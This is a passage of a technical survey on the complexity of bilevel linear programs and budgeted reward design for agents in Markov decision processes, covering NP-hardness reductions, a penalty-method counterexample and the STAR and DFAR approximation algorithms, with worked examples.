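which is the distance from $x$ to the nearest whole number. If the designer has to keep $y$ at 0, then $x$ must be exactly 0 or exactly 1. Buchheim (2023), in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations*, notes that the designer can also do without the coupling constraint $y = 0$ and minimize $y$ instead.

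A reduction from 3-SAT needs little more than this device. Take three true-or-false variables and four clauses: "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$", "not $x_1$, or $x_2$", "not $x_2$, or $x_3$", and "not $x_1$, or not $x_3$". Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not $x_1$" becomes $1 - x_1$. A clause holds if its terms add up to at least 1:

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \ge 1, \quad (1-x_1) + x_2 \ge 1, \quad (1-x_2) + x_3 \ge 1, \quad (1-x_1) + (1-x_3) \ge 1.$$

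If the variables can take any value between 0 and 1, these inequalities reveal nothing about the clauses. Setting every variable to one half satisfies all four, and would satisfy any other list of clauses with at least two terms each. The agent's role is to make the halves expensive. The designer solves

$$\min_{0 \le x \le 1}\; y_1 + y_2 + y_3 \quad \text{subject to the four inequalities},$$

while the agent maximizes $y_1 + y_2 + y_3$ subject to $0 \le y_i \le x_i$ and $y_i \le 1 - x_i$ for each $i$.

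Setting every $x_i$ to one half now gives the designer a cost of 1.5. The truth assignment $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = x_3 = 1$ satisfies all four clauses and gives a cost of 0. Adding the clause "$x_1$, or not $x_3$" gives a fifth inequality, $x_1 \ge x_3$. Together with the second and third inequalities, $x_2 \ge x_1$ and $x_3 \ge x_2$, it forces all three variables to be equal. The first and fourth inequalities then require their common value to lie between one third and one half. The designer's lowest cost rises from 0 to 1, reached when every variable is one third, and no truth assignment satisfies all five clauses.

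The same construction works for any number of variables and clauses. For $n$ variables, the agent chooses $n$ numbers subject to $3n$ constraints, and a computer can write the program in one pass through the clauses. The designer's minimum objective value is 0 if some assignment satisfies every clause and more than 0 otherwise. A polynomial-time algorithm for bilevel linear programs would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

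The pieces of the feasible set correspond to truth assignments. For each $i$, the agent's $y_i$ reaches either the limit $x_i$ or the limit $1 - x_i$, which gives $2^n$ combinations. Each combination describes the region around one corner of the cube of possible $x$, so solving one linear program per piece amounts to trying every assignment.

The agent in this example is easy to predict, since computing its best response takes only three comparisons. The problem is hard because the designer and the agent disagree about $y$. If the designer also wanted $y_1 + y_2 + y_3$ to be large, it could drop the condition that $y$ be a best response and maximize over $x$ and $y$ together, which is a single linear program. The agent would have no reason to deviate from the solution. The same is true whenever the designer's objective is the agent's objective plus some function of $x$ alone and there are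 no coupling constraints.

### From NP-hard to NP-complete

In 1985, Robert Jeroslow gave the first proof that bilevel linear programs are NP-hard. The result was a corollary of his work on longer chains of decision-makers, in which each additional decision-maker can raise the problem's complexity by one level of the polynomial hierarchy.

The result was little known when Ben-Ayed and Blair (1988), in *Computational Difficulties of Bilevel Linear Programming*, gave a simpler proof, which appeared in the journal *Operations Research* in 1990. They start from the knapsack problem: given whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a limit $L$, which of the numbers have the largest sum that does not exceed $L$? The designer maximizes

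$$\sum_i a_i x_i - M \sum_i y_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_i x_i \le L, \quad 0 \le x_i \le 1,$$

and the agent again sets $y_i = \min(x_i, 1 - x_i)$. With the numbers 3 and 5 and a limit of 7, the right answer is to take the 5 alone. A designer who can take fractions will be tempted to use up the limit by adding two thirds of the 3. If $M = 1$, this scores $7 - \tfrac13$, or about 6.67, and beats the right answer. Ben-Ayed and Blair prove that fractions never pay once $M$ exceeds the square of the largest number, which is 25 here. With $M = 26$ the same choice scores about −1.67.

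They also showed that two published algorithms could miss the optimum. One of these, the grid search that Bard had proposed in 1983, relied on the assumption that the bilevel optimum also maximizes some weighted average of the two parties' objectives. In their counterexample, the designer maximizes $x + y$ and the agent minimizes $y$, subject to

$$4x + 3y \ge 19, \qquad x + 2y \le 11, \qquad 3x + y \le 13.$$

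The designer does best with $x = 1$. The agent responds with $y = 5$, and the designer gets 6. Both would prefer the feasible point $x = 3$, $y = 4$, where the designer would get 7 and the agent would have a smaller $y$. That point therefore scores better than the bilevel optimum under every weighted average of their objectives. The designer cannot reach it, because an agent facing $x = 3$ would lower $y$ to 7/3. The grid search ends at $x = 4$, $y = 1$, where the designer gets only 5.

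A reduction from the knapsack problem proves hardness only when the numbers are long, since a simple method solves knapsack problems in time proportional to the number of items times the limit. Salas warns that the hardness result depends on writing the numbers in binary. In 1992, Hansen, Jaumard and Savard gave a reduction from a graph problem called Kernel. According to Henke and colleagues, they proved that bilevel linear programs are strongly NP-hard, which means that they remain NP-hard even if all the numbers are small. Their proof covers programs without coupling constraints in which the designer minimizes exactly what the agent maximizes. The satisfiability example above also has these features.

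In 1994 Vicente, Savard and Júdice proved that it is NP-hard even to check whether a given solution to a bilevel linear program is a local optimum, meaning that no small change can improve it.

These results left open whether the problem is in NP. Ben-Ayed and Blair had called it NP-complete, arguing that one can rewrite it as a mixed-integer program. Buchheim found no rigorous proof in the literature and supplied one in 2023. A good choice of $x$ and the agent's response would certify a yes-answer, but it is not obvious that any good choice has few enough digits to write down. Buchheim's certificate is instead a basis, which is a selection from the agent's problem that determines one of its optimal responses. Once the basis is fixed, the checker only has to test whether a list of linear constraints has a solution, which takes polynomial time. In the satisfiability example, the basis specifies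 for each $i$ whether $x_i$ or $1 - x_i$ limits $y_i$, which amounts to specifying the truth assignment.

The designer's question asks for an $x$ and a $y$ such that no alternative to $y$ is better for the agent. In general, a question of this form belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, but when the agent's problem is a linear program, the multipliers prove that $y$ is optimal, so there is no need to check every alternative. Under pessimistic tie-breaking, the certificate must name several more bases to show that even the worst of the agent's best responses meets the designer's target, but Buchheim proves that the problem is still in NP. Poss, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming*, reach the same conclusion for the optimistic case by a different method. They treat the agent's alternatives as unknown quantities that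 the designer's solution must withstand, and use linear programming theory to reduce the problem to a system with only one nonlinear constraint.

### One number is enough

In the reductions so far, the designer has one variable for each yes-or-no choice. Sugishita and Carvalho prove that the problem remains NP-complete even when the designer controls a single number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and has no constraints of its own, and all the agent's variables also lie between 0 and 1.

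Their proof has the agent unpack $\theta$ into $n$ binary digits $w_1, \dots, w_n$, which then serve as truth values. The agent starts with $u_1 = \theta$ and, at each step, computes

$$w_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u_i < \tfrac13, \\ 3u_i - 1 & \text{if } \tfrac13 \le u_i < \tfrac23, \\ 1 & \text{if } u_i \ge \tfrac23, \end{cases} \qquad\qquad u_{i+1} = 3u_i - 2w_i.$$

If $u_i$ is in the lowest third of the interval, the digit is 0, and if it is in the highest third, the digit is 1. In either case the second formula stretches that third to the full interval, and the agent reads the next digit in the same way. To encode the values 1, 0, 1, the designer writes them as base-3 digits with 2 in place of 1:

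$$\theta = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{0}{9} + \frac{2}{27} = \frac{20}{27}.$$

| Step | $u_i$ | Digit $w_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20/27 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The code uses base 3 because it needs the middle third. When the agent's linear program has a unique solution, that solution changes continuously with $\theta$, so a digit cannot jump from 0 to 1 as it would have to in base 2. In base 3, the digit can rise gradually across the middle third, and the designer avoids the values of $\theta$ for which any digit is strictly between 0 and 1.

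The agent carries out these steps by solving one linear program, which minimizes a weighted sum. The terms of the sum include nonnegative variables $s_i \ge \tfrac32 u_i - \tfrac12$ and $t_i \ge \tfrac32 u_i - 1$, and the constraints set the digit $w_i = 2(s_i - t_i)$. If $u_i$ is at least 2/3, the smallest permitted values of $s_i$ and $t_i$ differ by one half, so the digit is 1. The agent could reduce the terms from later steps by inflating an early digit, so Sugishita and Carvalho give each step a far larger weight than the steps after it. These weights are exponentially large but can be written with polynomially many digits.

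Further variables compute whether the digits satisfy a given logical formula. The designer's best total is 1 if some assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if none does, so even a rough approximation accurate enough to distinguish 1 from 0 would be NP-hard to compute. The designer also cannot search by trying values of $\theta$ at regular intervals, because with 50 digits, neighbouring codes can be as close as $2/3^{50}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-24}$.

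In this program $\theta$ changes the agent's constraints, whereas a reward changes its objective. Sugishita and Carvalho extend their proof to rewards by replacing the agent's linear program with its dual, which moves $\theta$ from the constraints to the objective. The designer now sets a single price between 0 and 1 on one of the agent's activities, with everything else about the agent fixed. The decision version of this problem is still NP-complete.

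By contrast, earlier work cited by Sugishita and Carvalho shows that the designer can set tolls on a fixed number of roads in polynomial time. A driver either uses a toll road or does not, so with one toll there are only two cases to compare. In the hard instances, the agent can scale the priced activity up and down, and the agent's best response changes exponentially many times as the price rises.

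The problem also becomes easy if the agent's side is small. Sugishita and Carvalho (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming*, list the cases side by side. With continuous variables, the problem is NP-complete when the number of designer variables is fixed, but it takes polynomial time when the number of agent variables or the number of agent constraints is fixed. (If the agent's variables must be whole numbers, some of these cases become much harder.)

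The union of polyhedra explains why the problem is easy when the agent has few constraints or few variables. An agent with 10 constraints produces at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, linear programs, however many variables the designer has. If the agent has 3 variables and 100 constraints, three constraints are always enough to prove that a response is optimal, so it is enough to consider the 161,700 ways to choose three constraints out of 100, rather than all $2^{100}$ combinations. For a fixed number of agent variables, this count grows as a fixed power of the number of constraints. The running time thus depends mainly on how many different ways the agent can respond, and limiting the designer to a few simple instruments does little to reduce it.

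### Settling for a local optimum

A designer who cannot find the best scheme might accept one that no small change improves. Sugishita and Carvalho show how to find such a scheme in polynomial time when the designer has a single variable, $\theta$. The designer's total is then a continuous function of $\theta$ made up of straight segments. The algorithm first checks whether either end of the interval is a local optimum. If not, it computes the slope of the total on each side of the midpoint. It stops if the total rises in neither direction, and otherwise keeps a half in which the total rises from the midpoint. Each halving fixes one more binary digit of $\theta$. Any corner of the function is a fraction with a limited number of digits, so the interval soon becomes too short to contain more than one corner.

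An algorithm that looks only for local optima may return a solution far from the best. *On the Complexity of Finding Locally Optimal Solutions in Bilevel Linear Optimization* (Prokopyev and Ralphs, 2024) gives an example in which the designer maximizes $x - 10y$ and the agent again sets $y = \min(x, 1-x)$. The designer's objective is 0 at $x = 0$, falls to −4.5 at $x = 1/2$, and then rises to 1 at $x = 1$. Both ends are local optima, so the algorithm may return $x = 0$, the worse of the two.

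Prokopyev and Ralphs prove that, with many designer variables, it is NP-hard to find even a local optimum, or a point within a distance of $c^n$ from one, where $n$ is the total number of variables and $c$ is any positive constant. They start from the problem of deciding whether a network has $k$ points with no links among them. Following a proof by Ahmadi and Zhang for quadratic programs, they place the local optimum at the origin for one answer and on a distant boundary for the other. The two locations are so far apart that any point within $c^n$ of a local optimum reveals the answer.

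Prokopyev and Ralphs show that, assuming P differs from NP, there is no quick way to construct a local optimum that is easy to recognize. The result by Vicente and colleagues did not rule this out because it concerned only the difficulty of recognizing local optima.

### When no penalty is large enough

The knapsack reduction replaced the requirement $y = 0$ with a term $-M\sum_i y_i$ in the designer's objective. The single-variable proof uses the same technique to ensure that the digits are binary. These terms reduce the designer's objective when it violates its own constraints, unlike the penalties on actions in earlier sections, which reduce the agent's objective. The replacement simplifies the problem only if a large enough weight $M$ leaves the solution unchanged.

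Henke and colleagues stated a theorem about replacing the designer's coupling constraints with a penalty. They give the agent one more variable, $e \ge 0$, which measures how much the solution violates those constraints. The agent's objective ignores $e$. The designer drops the constraints and adds $M e$ to the objective it minimizes. According to the theorem, for every bilevel linear program that has an optimal solution, some finite $M$ gives a new program with the same optimal solutions.

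Sugishita and Carvalho found a counterexample with two variables. The designer chooses $u$ to be as small as possible, subject to the coupling constraint $v \ge 0$. The agent minimizes $v$ subject to $v \ge -1$ and $v \ge u$, so it sets $v$ to the larger of $-1$ and $u$. The coupling constraint therefore holds only when $u \ge 0$, and the designer's unique best choice is $u = 0$.

In the version with a penalty, the designer minimizes $u + Me$, and the agent's constraints include $v + e \ge 0$. The agent is indifferent between all permitted values of $e$, and under optimistic tie-breaking it picks the smallest. With $M = 1{,}000$, the designer faces the following costs:

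| Designer's $u$ | Agent's $v$ | Violation $e$ | Designer's cost $u + 1{,}000e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 499.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 999 |
| −1,000 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −5,000 | −1 | 1 | −4,000 |

Lowering $u$ slightly below 0 raises the designer's objective because of the penalty. But the agent never lets $v$ fall below −1, so the violation never has to exceed 1 and the penalty stops growing at 1,000. The designer can then lower $u$ without limit and make its objective arbitrarily negative. A larger $M$ only changes how far $u$ must fall before the designer gains, so the replacement fails for every weight.

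The proof by Henke and colleagues has an error in its last step. It uses numerical bounds that are valid for the original program, but Sugishita and Carvalho point out that these may not hold once the penalty replaces the constraint. The classification of the problem as NP-complete does not depend on the theorem, because the 1992 hardness proof needs no coupling constraints and Buchheim's proof of membership in NP allows for them.

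A large enough weight does work if the original program has a feasible solution and the designer's cost in the penalized program is bounded below. Sugishita and Carvalho prove that the two programs then have the same optimal value and the same optimal solutions, with $e = 0$, for every $M$ above an explicit threshold. If an optimal solution had a positive violation, there would also be one in which $e$ is a positive fraction with a limited number of digits, so $e$ could not be arbitrarily close to zero. The designer's saving from the violation is also bounded, because it too depends on numbers of limited length. If the weight exceeds the ratio of the largest possible saving to the smallest possible violation, the penalty for a violation is therefore always larger than the saving. The threshold can be enormous, but it has only polynomially many digits.

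In the counterexample, adding a lower limit on $u$ restores the second condition. If the designer cannot set $u$ below −5,000, any weight above 5,000 makes $u = 0$ the best choice again. In the single-variable proof, every variable lies between 0 and 1, so the designer's cost cannot fall without limit and the penalty is valid.

The other condition is needed because the penalized program can have a solution when the original has none. Suppose the agent's constraints force $v = 0$ while the designer requires $v \ge 1$. The original program has no solution, but the penalized program has one with $e = 1$ and a cost of $M$. If $e$ is positive at the optimum even though $M$ is above the threshold and the cost has a lower limit, the designer can conclude that the original constraints have no solution.

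## Spending a limited budget of bonuses

A bonus in an MDP changes what the agent does in a state only if it is large enough, so a designer with a limited budget faces a series of yes-or-no choices about which changes to induce. In one experiment, Zhang and Parkes simulate parents who want their child to walk straight home from school, while the child would rather go to the park and stay there. Their budget is usually enough to get the child to come home after stopping at the park, but rarely enough to get the child to walk straight home. The parents need to find the best behavior they can induce within their budget, a problem Zhang and Parkes call value-based policy teaching.

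### Policy teaching and the knapsack problem

The agent in this problem acts indefinitely, discounts the future by a factor $\gamma$ per step and receives its own reward $R(s)$ in each state $s$. The designer receives $G(s)$ and can add a bonus $\Delta(s)$ to the agent's reward. Write $V_G^\pi$ and $V_\Delta^\pi$ for the expected discounted totals of $G$ and $\Delta$ from the start state when the agent follows the policy $\pi$. The designer solves

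$$\max_{\Delta,\,\pi}\; V_G^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \text{ is optimal for } R+\Delta, \qquad V_\Delta^\pi \le D, \qquad 0 \le \Delta(s) \le \Delta_{\max}.$$

The cap $D$ limits the designer's expected payment, so a bonus the agent never collects does not count toward it. A linear program can find the bonuses for a known target policy, but here the policy must also be found.

Zhang and Parkes prove that the problem is NP-hard by a reduction from the knapsack problem, in the version where each item has a value $v_i$ and a separate weight $c_i$ that counts towards the limit. The agent passes a row of forks, one for each item, and can take or skip a detour at each. If it takes the $i$-th detour, it loses $c_i$ and the designer gains $v_i$. Because both the agent and the designer discount the future, the reduction multiplies the rewards at the $i$-th fork by $\gamma^{-i}$, which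 cancels the discounting back to the start.

In this example, three detours have costs 5, 4 and 4 and values 10, 7 and 7, and the cap is 8. The rewards below use $\gamma = 1/2$.

| Detour | Cost and value at the start | Agent's reward on arrival | Designer's reward on arrival | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 10 | −10 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 4, 7 | −16 | 28 | 16 |
| 3 | 4, 7 | −32 | 56 | 32 |

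The agent takes a detour if the bonus covers its cost. Suppose the designer has a budget of 8 and buys the most valuable detour, detour 1, first. This spends 5 and brings 10, but leaves too little for either of the others. Ranking the detours by value per unit of cost also puts detour 1 first, so it gives the same result. The best choice is to buy the other two detours, which uses the whole budget and brings 14.

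With $n$ detours, the MDP has only $2n+2$ states and the agent just compares two numbers at each fork, but the designer has $2^n$ combinations of detours to consider. Subtracting the payments from the designer's objective doesn't make the problem easier if the budget is still capped. Zhang and Parkes raise each detour's value to the designer by its cost, to 15, 11 and 11 in the example, so the net gains are again 10, 7 and 7.

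### A budget for posted bonuses

Ben-Porat and colleagues count spending differently. Their designer attaches a bonus $R^B(s,a) \ge 0$ to actions in states, and the sum of all the posted bonuses may not exceed a budget $B$, whether or not the agent ever collects them. The designer then maximizes its own expected reward over a fixed number of steps. (*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses bonuses of the same form for several agents at once, each of which acts in its own MDP.)

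Their version of the knapsack reduction uses a tree with one chance event. From the start state, the agent moves to one of $n$ forks, each with probability $1/n$, where it either takes or skips a detour. The designer must set its bonuses before it knows which fork the agent will reach. With the three detours above and a budget of 8, bonuses of 4 on detours 2 and 3 bring the designer an average of $(7+7)/3$, or about 4.67, while a bonus of 5 on detour 1 brings an average of 3.33.

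If the designer moves 0.01 from one of the bonuses of 4 to the other, the agent skips the detour with the smaller bonus and the designer's average halves to 2.33. The loss depends on the value of the detour, which could be any amount, and not on the size of the shift. Between such jumps the designer's total is constant, so methods that follow a slope have none to use. Ben-Porat and colleagues conclude that the usual tools of bilevel optimization do not suit the problem. They note that Yu and Ho avoided the jumps in 2022 by assuming an agent of bounded rationality, which makes the problem continuous.

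In MDPs without cycles, the designer can secure the same behavior without relying on the agent to break ties in the designer's favor. For an arbitrarily small extra amount, the designer can add a tiny bonus to each planned action, making each bonus larger than the sum of all later ones.

### STAR: trees with chance events

Ben-Porat and colleagues give an algorithm called STAR for trees, which are MDPs where each state can be reached directly from only one other state. The state that follows an action may still be random. Without this randomness, the problem would be easy, because each policy would lead to a single leaf and the designer could check the leaves one by one.

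STAR begins with what the agent would do without bonuses. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most the agent can expect to earn from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the most it can expect if it takes action $a$ first. To switch the agent to $a$, the designer has to make up the difference:

$$r(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a).$$

This price stays the same when the designer posts bonuses further down the tree, provided those bonuses are no larger than necessary. Suppose the agent can go to X or to Y. At Y it can earn 6. At X it can earn 5 from one action or 3 from another, and the designer wants the action worth 3. A bonus of 2 makes the agent indifferent between the actions at X, but X is still worth only 5 to it, so the designer must also add a bonus of 1 for going there. The agent ends up with 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, which it could have earned without any bonuses. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that, throughout the tree,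 bonuses no larger than necessary leave the agent with what it could have earned without them. STAR can therefore compute every price once, before it decides where to spend.

The algorithm then divides the budget into units of size $\varepsilon$ and fills in a table from the leaves up. The entry $U(s,b)$ is the most the designer can expect from $s$ onwards if it posts bonuses worth at most $b$ in that part of the tree. With $\hat r(s,a)$ for the price rounded up to whole units,

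$$U(s,b) = \max_{a:\,\hat r(s,a)\le b}\Big\{ R^P(s,a) + \max_{\sum b_{s'} = b-\hat r(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, U(s',b_{s'}) \Big\},$$

where $R^P$ is the designer's reward. The inner maximum divides what is left after paying for $a$ among the states that may follow. A second table computes it by adding one of these states at a time. When the algorithm reaches the root, it traces its choices back down the tree and posts the corresponding bonuses.

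In the example with $\varepsilon = 1$, the entry for the first fork is 0 for budgets below 5 and 10 for budgets of 5 or more. The entries for the other two forks each rise from 0 to 7 at a budget of 4. At the root, the algorithm compares all the ways to divide 8 units among the three forks and finds that giving them 0, 4 and 4 is best.

Rounding wastes less than one unit per bonus. With a budget of $B + \varepsilon|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, STAR therefore does at least as well as the best scheme with a budget of $B$. Its running time is proportional to $|A|\,|S|\,k\,(B/\varepsilon)^3$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $k$ the largest number of states that can follow any one state. To overspend by at most a fraction $\alpha$, the designer sets $\varepsilon = \alpha B/|S|$, and the time becomes proportional to

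$$|A|\,|S|\,k\,\left(\frac{|S|}{\alpha}\right)^3.$$

The example has 10 states, so overspending by at most 1% requires units of 0.008, or about 1,000 units in all. Halving $\alpha$ multiplies the running time by about eight. The running time is polynomial in both the input size and $1/\alpha$, which makes the algorithm a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme.

If a designer with a strict limit runs STAR with a slightly smaller budget, the guaranteed result may be much smaller. In the example, reducing the budget from 8 to 7.99 lowers the optimum from 4.67 to 3.33, and STAR's guarantee then refers to the lower figure. If the agent is willing to give up a small amount $\delta$ of its own total for the designer's benefit, the overspending is unnecessary. Ben-Porat and colleagues adapt STAR for that case to match the original optimum within the original budget.

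### DFAR: many routes, no chance events

In many MDPs, several routes lead to the same state. STAR would assign that state a separate budget for each route, but the designer can offer only one set of bonuses there. Ben-Porat and colleagues give another algorithm, DFAR, for problems with merging routes but no chance events.

Without chance, a policy traces a single path from the start. The bonuses needed along the path add up to what the agent gives up by following it, so the designer can afford the path exactly when

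$$V^\pi_A \ge V^*_A - B,$$

where $V^\pi_A$ is the agent's own reward along the path and $V^*_A$ is the most it could earn without bonuses. The designer needs to know only two numbers about each path, the agent's total and its own. If another path gives both parties at least as much, and one of them more, the designer can discard the worse path.

DFAR works backwards from the end. At each state, it computes the pairs of totals possible from that state on by adding the two parties' immediate rewards to the pairs at the next state, then deletes the dominated pairs. For the row of three detours, without discounting, it finds the following.

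| Forks considered | Remaining pairs (agent's total, designer's total) |
|---|---|
| Detour 3 | (0, 0), (−4, 7) |
| Detours 2 and 3 | (0, 0), (−4, 7), (−8, 14) |
| All three | (0, 0), (−4, 7), (−5, 10), (−8, 14), (−9, 17), (−13, 24) |

The agent gets 0 without bonuses, so a budget of 8 covers every pair in which the agent's total is at least −8. The best of these for the designer is (−8, 14). The same list gives the answer for any other budget. With a budget of 9, for example, the designer's best total is 17.

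The list could double in length at every fork. DFAR prevents this by rounding all rewards to multiples of $\varepsilon$. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the process lasts $H$ steps, the agent's total can take only about $H/\varepsilon$ values, and the algorithm needs to keep just the best designer's total for each. If the rewards are multiples of $\varepsilon$ to begin with, the result is optimal. Otherwise DFAR needs a budget of $B + H\varepsilon$ to come within $H\varepsilon$ of the best result for a budget of $B$. Its running time is proportional to

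$$|S|\,|A|\,\frac{H}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{|A|H}{\varepsilon}$$

if the process has no cycles. If it does, DFAR makes a separate copy of each state for each step, which multiplies the time by about $H$. Both algorithms can also handle bonuses that cost more to post on some actions than on others, though DFAR must then record a third number, the cost, with each pair.

Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on 10,000 random processes of five steps, with ten states per layer, ten actions in each state and rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Without a budget, the designer averaged 2.5, the expected total of five random rewards. With a budget of 1, DFAR's average result was better than its guarantee for every $\varepsilon$ they tried, and it approached the optimum as $\varepsilon$ shrank. They found the optimum by exhaustive search, which was feasible because each process has only 100,000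 paths.

The deterministic problem is still NP-hard. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove this by a reduction from finding the shortest route through a network when the route's total weight may not exceed a limit. But DFAR shows that the problem, like the knapsack problem, becomes easy when the numbers have few digits.

### Chance and merging routes together

Allocating a limited budget of bonuses can be hard in an MDP with both chance events and merging routes, even when every reward is 0 or 1. The proof uses only the vertex cover problem, which is to find the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link.

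A network can be turned into a design problem in which chance picks one of the links and the agent moves to either end of it. There the agent chooses between an action that gives it 1 and the designer 0, and an action that gives it 0 and the designer 1. A bonus of 1 on the second action makes the agent indifferent at that point, and the same bonus works for every link that ends there. To be sure of getting 1, the designer must place a bonus of 1 at each point in a set that touches every link. Such a set is a vertex cover, so a budget of $k$ is enough exactly when the network has a vertex cover of $k$ points.

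The problem remains hard even if slight overspending is allowed. Bollini and colleagues cite a theorem that Alimonti and Kann proved in 2000 for networks in which no point has more than three links. For some constant $\epsilon > 0$, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks with a cover of $k$ points from networks in which every cover has at least $(1+\epsilon)k$ points. Suppose an algorithm could match the best result for a budget of $k$ by spending $(1+\alpha)k$, with $\alpha$ smaller than $\epsilon$. It would find a cover of fewer than $(1+\epsilon)k$ points whenever a cover of $k$ points exists, which would distinguish the two kinds of network. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can offer STAR's guarantee for all MDPs. The problem is strongly NP-hard, unlike the knapsack problem.

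### Three ways to charge for bonuses

The same bonuses can fit the budget under one definition and exceed it under another. In the tree with three equally likely forks, the agent reaches only one fork and collects at most one bonus.

| Detours with bonuses | Total posted | Average payment | Designer's average reward | Reward minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 and 3 | 8 | 2.67 | 4.67 | 2.00 |
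| 1, 2 and 3 | 13 | 4.33 | 8.00 | 3.67 |

With a cap of 8 on posted bonuses, the designer must leave out detour 1, but with the same cap on the average payment, the designer can buy all three detours. A limit on posted bonuses fits a designer who has to set the money aside in advance, while a limit on average payments is more natural if only the money that changes hands matters.

If the designer can attach bonuses to actions, a cap on the average payment has a simple meaning. Suppose that in every state the designer pays exactly the price $r(s,a)$ for the action it wants. The agent then expects to earn $V^*_A$ in total, just as it would have without bonuses. Of this, it gets $V^\pi_A$ from its own rewards, so the designer pays the rest, $V^*_A - V^\pi_A$. No other bonuses can induce $\pi$ for less, because the agent can always keep to its old policy and earn at least $V^*_A$. The designer's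 problem is therefore

$$\max_\pi\; V^\pi_P \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^*_A - V^\pi_A \le D,$$

where $V^\pi_P$ is the designer's expected total. The agent's best response no longer appears in it. What remains is a constrained MDP, which asks for the best policy whose expected cost stays below a limit.

Constrained MDPs are easy to solve if the policy may be random, because a linear program can then find the best policy (McMahan, 2024, *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*). In the original row of detours with a cap of 8, the designer could choose at random between two schemes. It would buy detours 1 and 2, for 9, with probability 3/4, and otherwise buy detour 1 alone, for 5. On average it would spend 8 and get 15.25, compared with 14 from the best single scheme. The designer thus avoids the knapsack problem if its limit applies only to average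 spending and it may choose its scheme at random.

If the policy has to be deterministic, the problem is NP-hard again, but McMahan gives a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for processes with a fixed number of steps. It stays within the cap and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value, in time proportional to $H^7|S|^5|A|\,r_{\max}^3/\varepsilon^3$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The large exponents make it slow on all but small problems. The policy's action in a state also depends on a running record of how much value the policy still has to deliver, so a designer who used the scheme to set bonuses would have to let the bonuses depend on that record too.

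With fixed bonuses and an agent that acts indefinitely under a fixed policy, as in the model of Zhang and Parkes, no such scheme exists unless P = NP. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (Feinberg, 2000) shows that finding the best deterministic policy in a constrained MDP includes the problem of deciding whether a network has a tour that visits every point exactly once. The same idea works for bonuses. Suppose an agent travels among ten towns, gets 1 each time it is at home, and discounts the future by 0.9 per step. The designer loses 1 each time the agent is at home. An agent that returns home every $k$ steps earns

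$$\frac{1}{1-0.9^k}.$$

The agent earns 5.26 if it can go to a neighbouring town and straight back, and 1.54 on a tour of all ten towns. Let the cap on bonuses be the difference, about 3.73. An agent with a fixed policy always leaves a given town by the same road, so it can't pass through a town twice and still get home, and $k$ is at most 10. To keep the agent away from home for good, the designer would have to offer bonuses worth 4.26, which is more than the cap. With the best bonuses, the designer loses 1.54 if a full tour exists and at least 1.63 if not. For $N$ towns and a discount factor of $1 - 1/N$, this gap shrinks only in proportion to $1/N$, so an approximation scheme that ran in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ could detect it.

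### Net payoff without a cap

In 2008, Zhang and Parkes left open how hard the problem is if the designer has no cap and maximizes its reward minus its payments. For bonuses on actions, the formula for the average payment gives the answer. The designer's net payoff from inducing $\pi$ is

$$V^\pi_P - \big(V^*_A - V^\pi_A\big) = \big(V^\pi_P + V^\pi_A\big) - V^*_A,$$

and $V^*_A$ does not depend on what the designer does. The designer should therefore induce the policy that maximizes the sum of the two parties' rewards. Finding this policy is an ordinary MDP, which takes polynomial time, and the prices $r(s,a)$ then give the bonuses. In the row of detours, the designer buys every detour that is worth more to it than it costs the agent. That means all three, for a net payoff of 5 + 3 + 3 = 11. The cap made the knapsack problem hard because money spent on one detour was no longer available for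 another.

A result by Savas and colleagues fits this pattern. Their problem also has no cap, and a designer who knows the agent's rewards can find in polynomial time the cheapest bonuses that lead the agent to a target state.

However, Zhang and Parkes's formal model attaches bonuses to states. A bonus on a state rewards every action that leads there, so the designer may be unable to reward one action without also making others more attractive. The argument above therefore fails in this model, and the question as they posed it appears to remain open.

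The closest results concern designers who cannot see the agent's actions. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that work on reward design usually leaves out this difficulty, which is central to the economic theory of contracts. In this setting, Bollini and colleagues show that when payments ignore the past, even getting within some constant fraction of the best result is NP-hard. Their designer has no binding cap and maximizes its reward minus its payments.

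Their proof also uses vertex cover, but in it bonuses are costly because the designer sometimes overpays the agent. The agent sometimes starts at a link of the network and must bear a cost to reach either of the link's two endpoints. To draw the agent to an endpoint and have it work hard there, the designer has to promise 3/4 at that point. At other times chance puts the agent directly at a point. The designer would then do better to promise 1/4, which induces a cheaper action and leaves the designer 3/8 on average, compared with 1/4 under the higher promise. The designer therefore wants to make the higher promise at as few points as possible, while still making it at one or both endpoints of every link.

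Payments that depend on the whole history avoid this hardness and can also earn the designer more. In an example by Bollini and colleagues, the agent first chooses whether to bear a cost of 1/4 for the designer's benefit. It can later do a second task, which costs it 1/2 but for which the designer has to pay 3/4. Under fixed payments, the designer also pays the agent 1/4 for the first choice and nets 2. If payments can depend on the past, the designer pays nothing for the first choice and offers the 3/4 only to an agent that bore the first cost. The agent's surplus of 1/4 from the second task covers that cost, and the designer nets 2.25.

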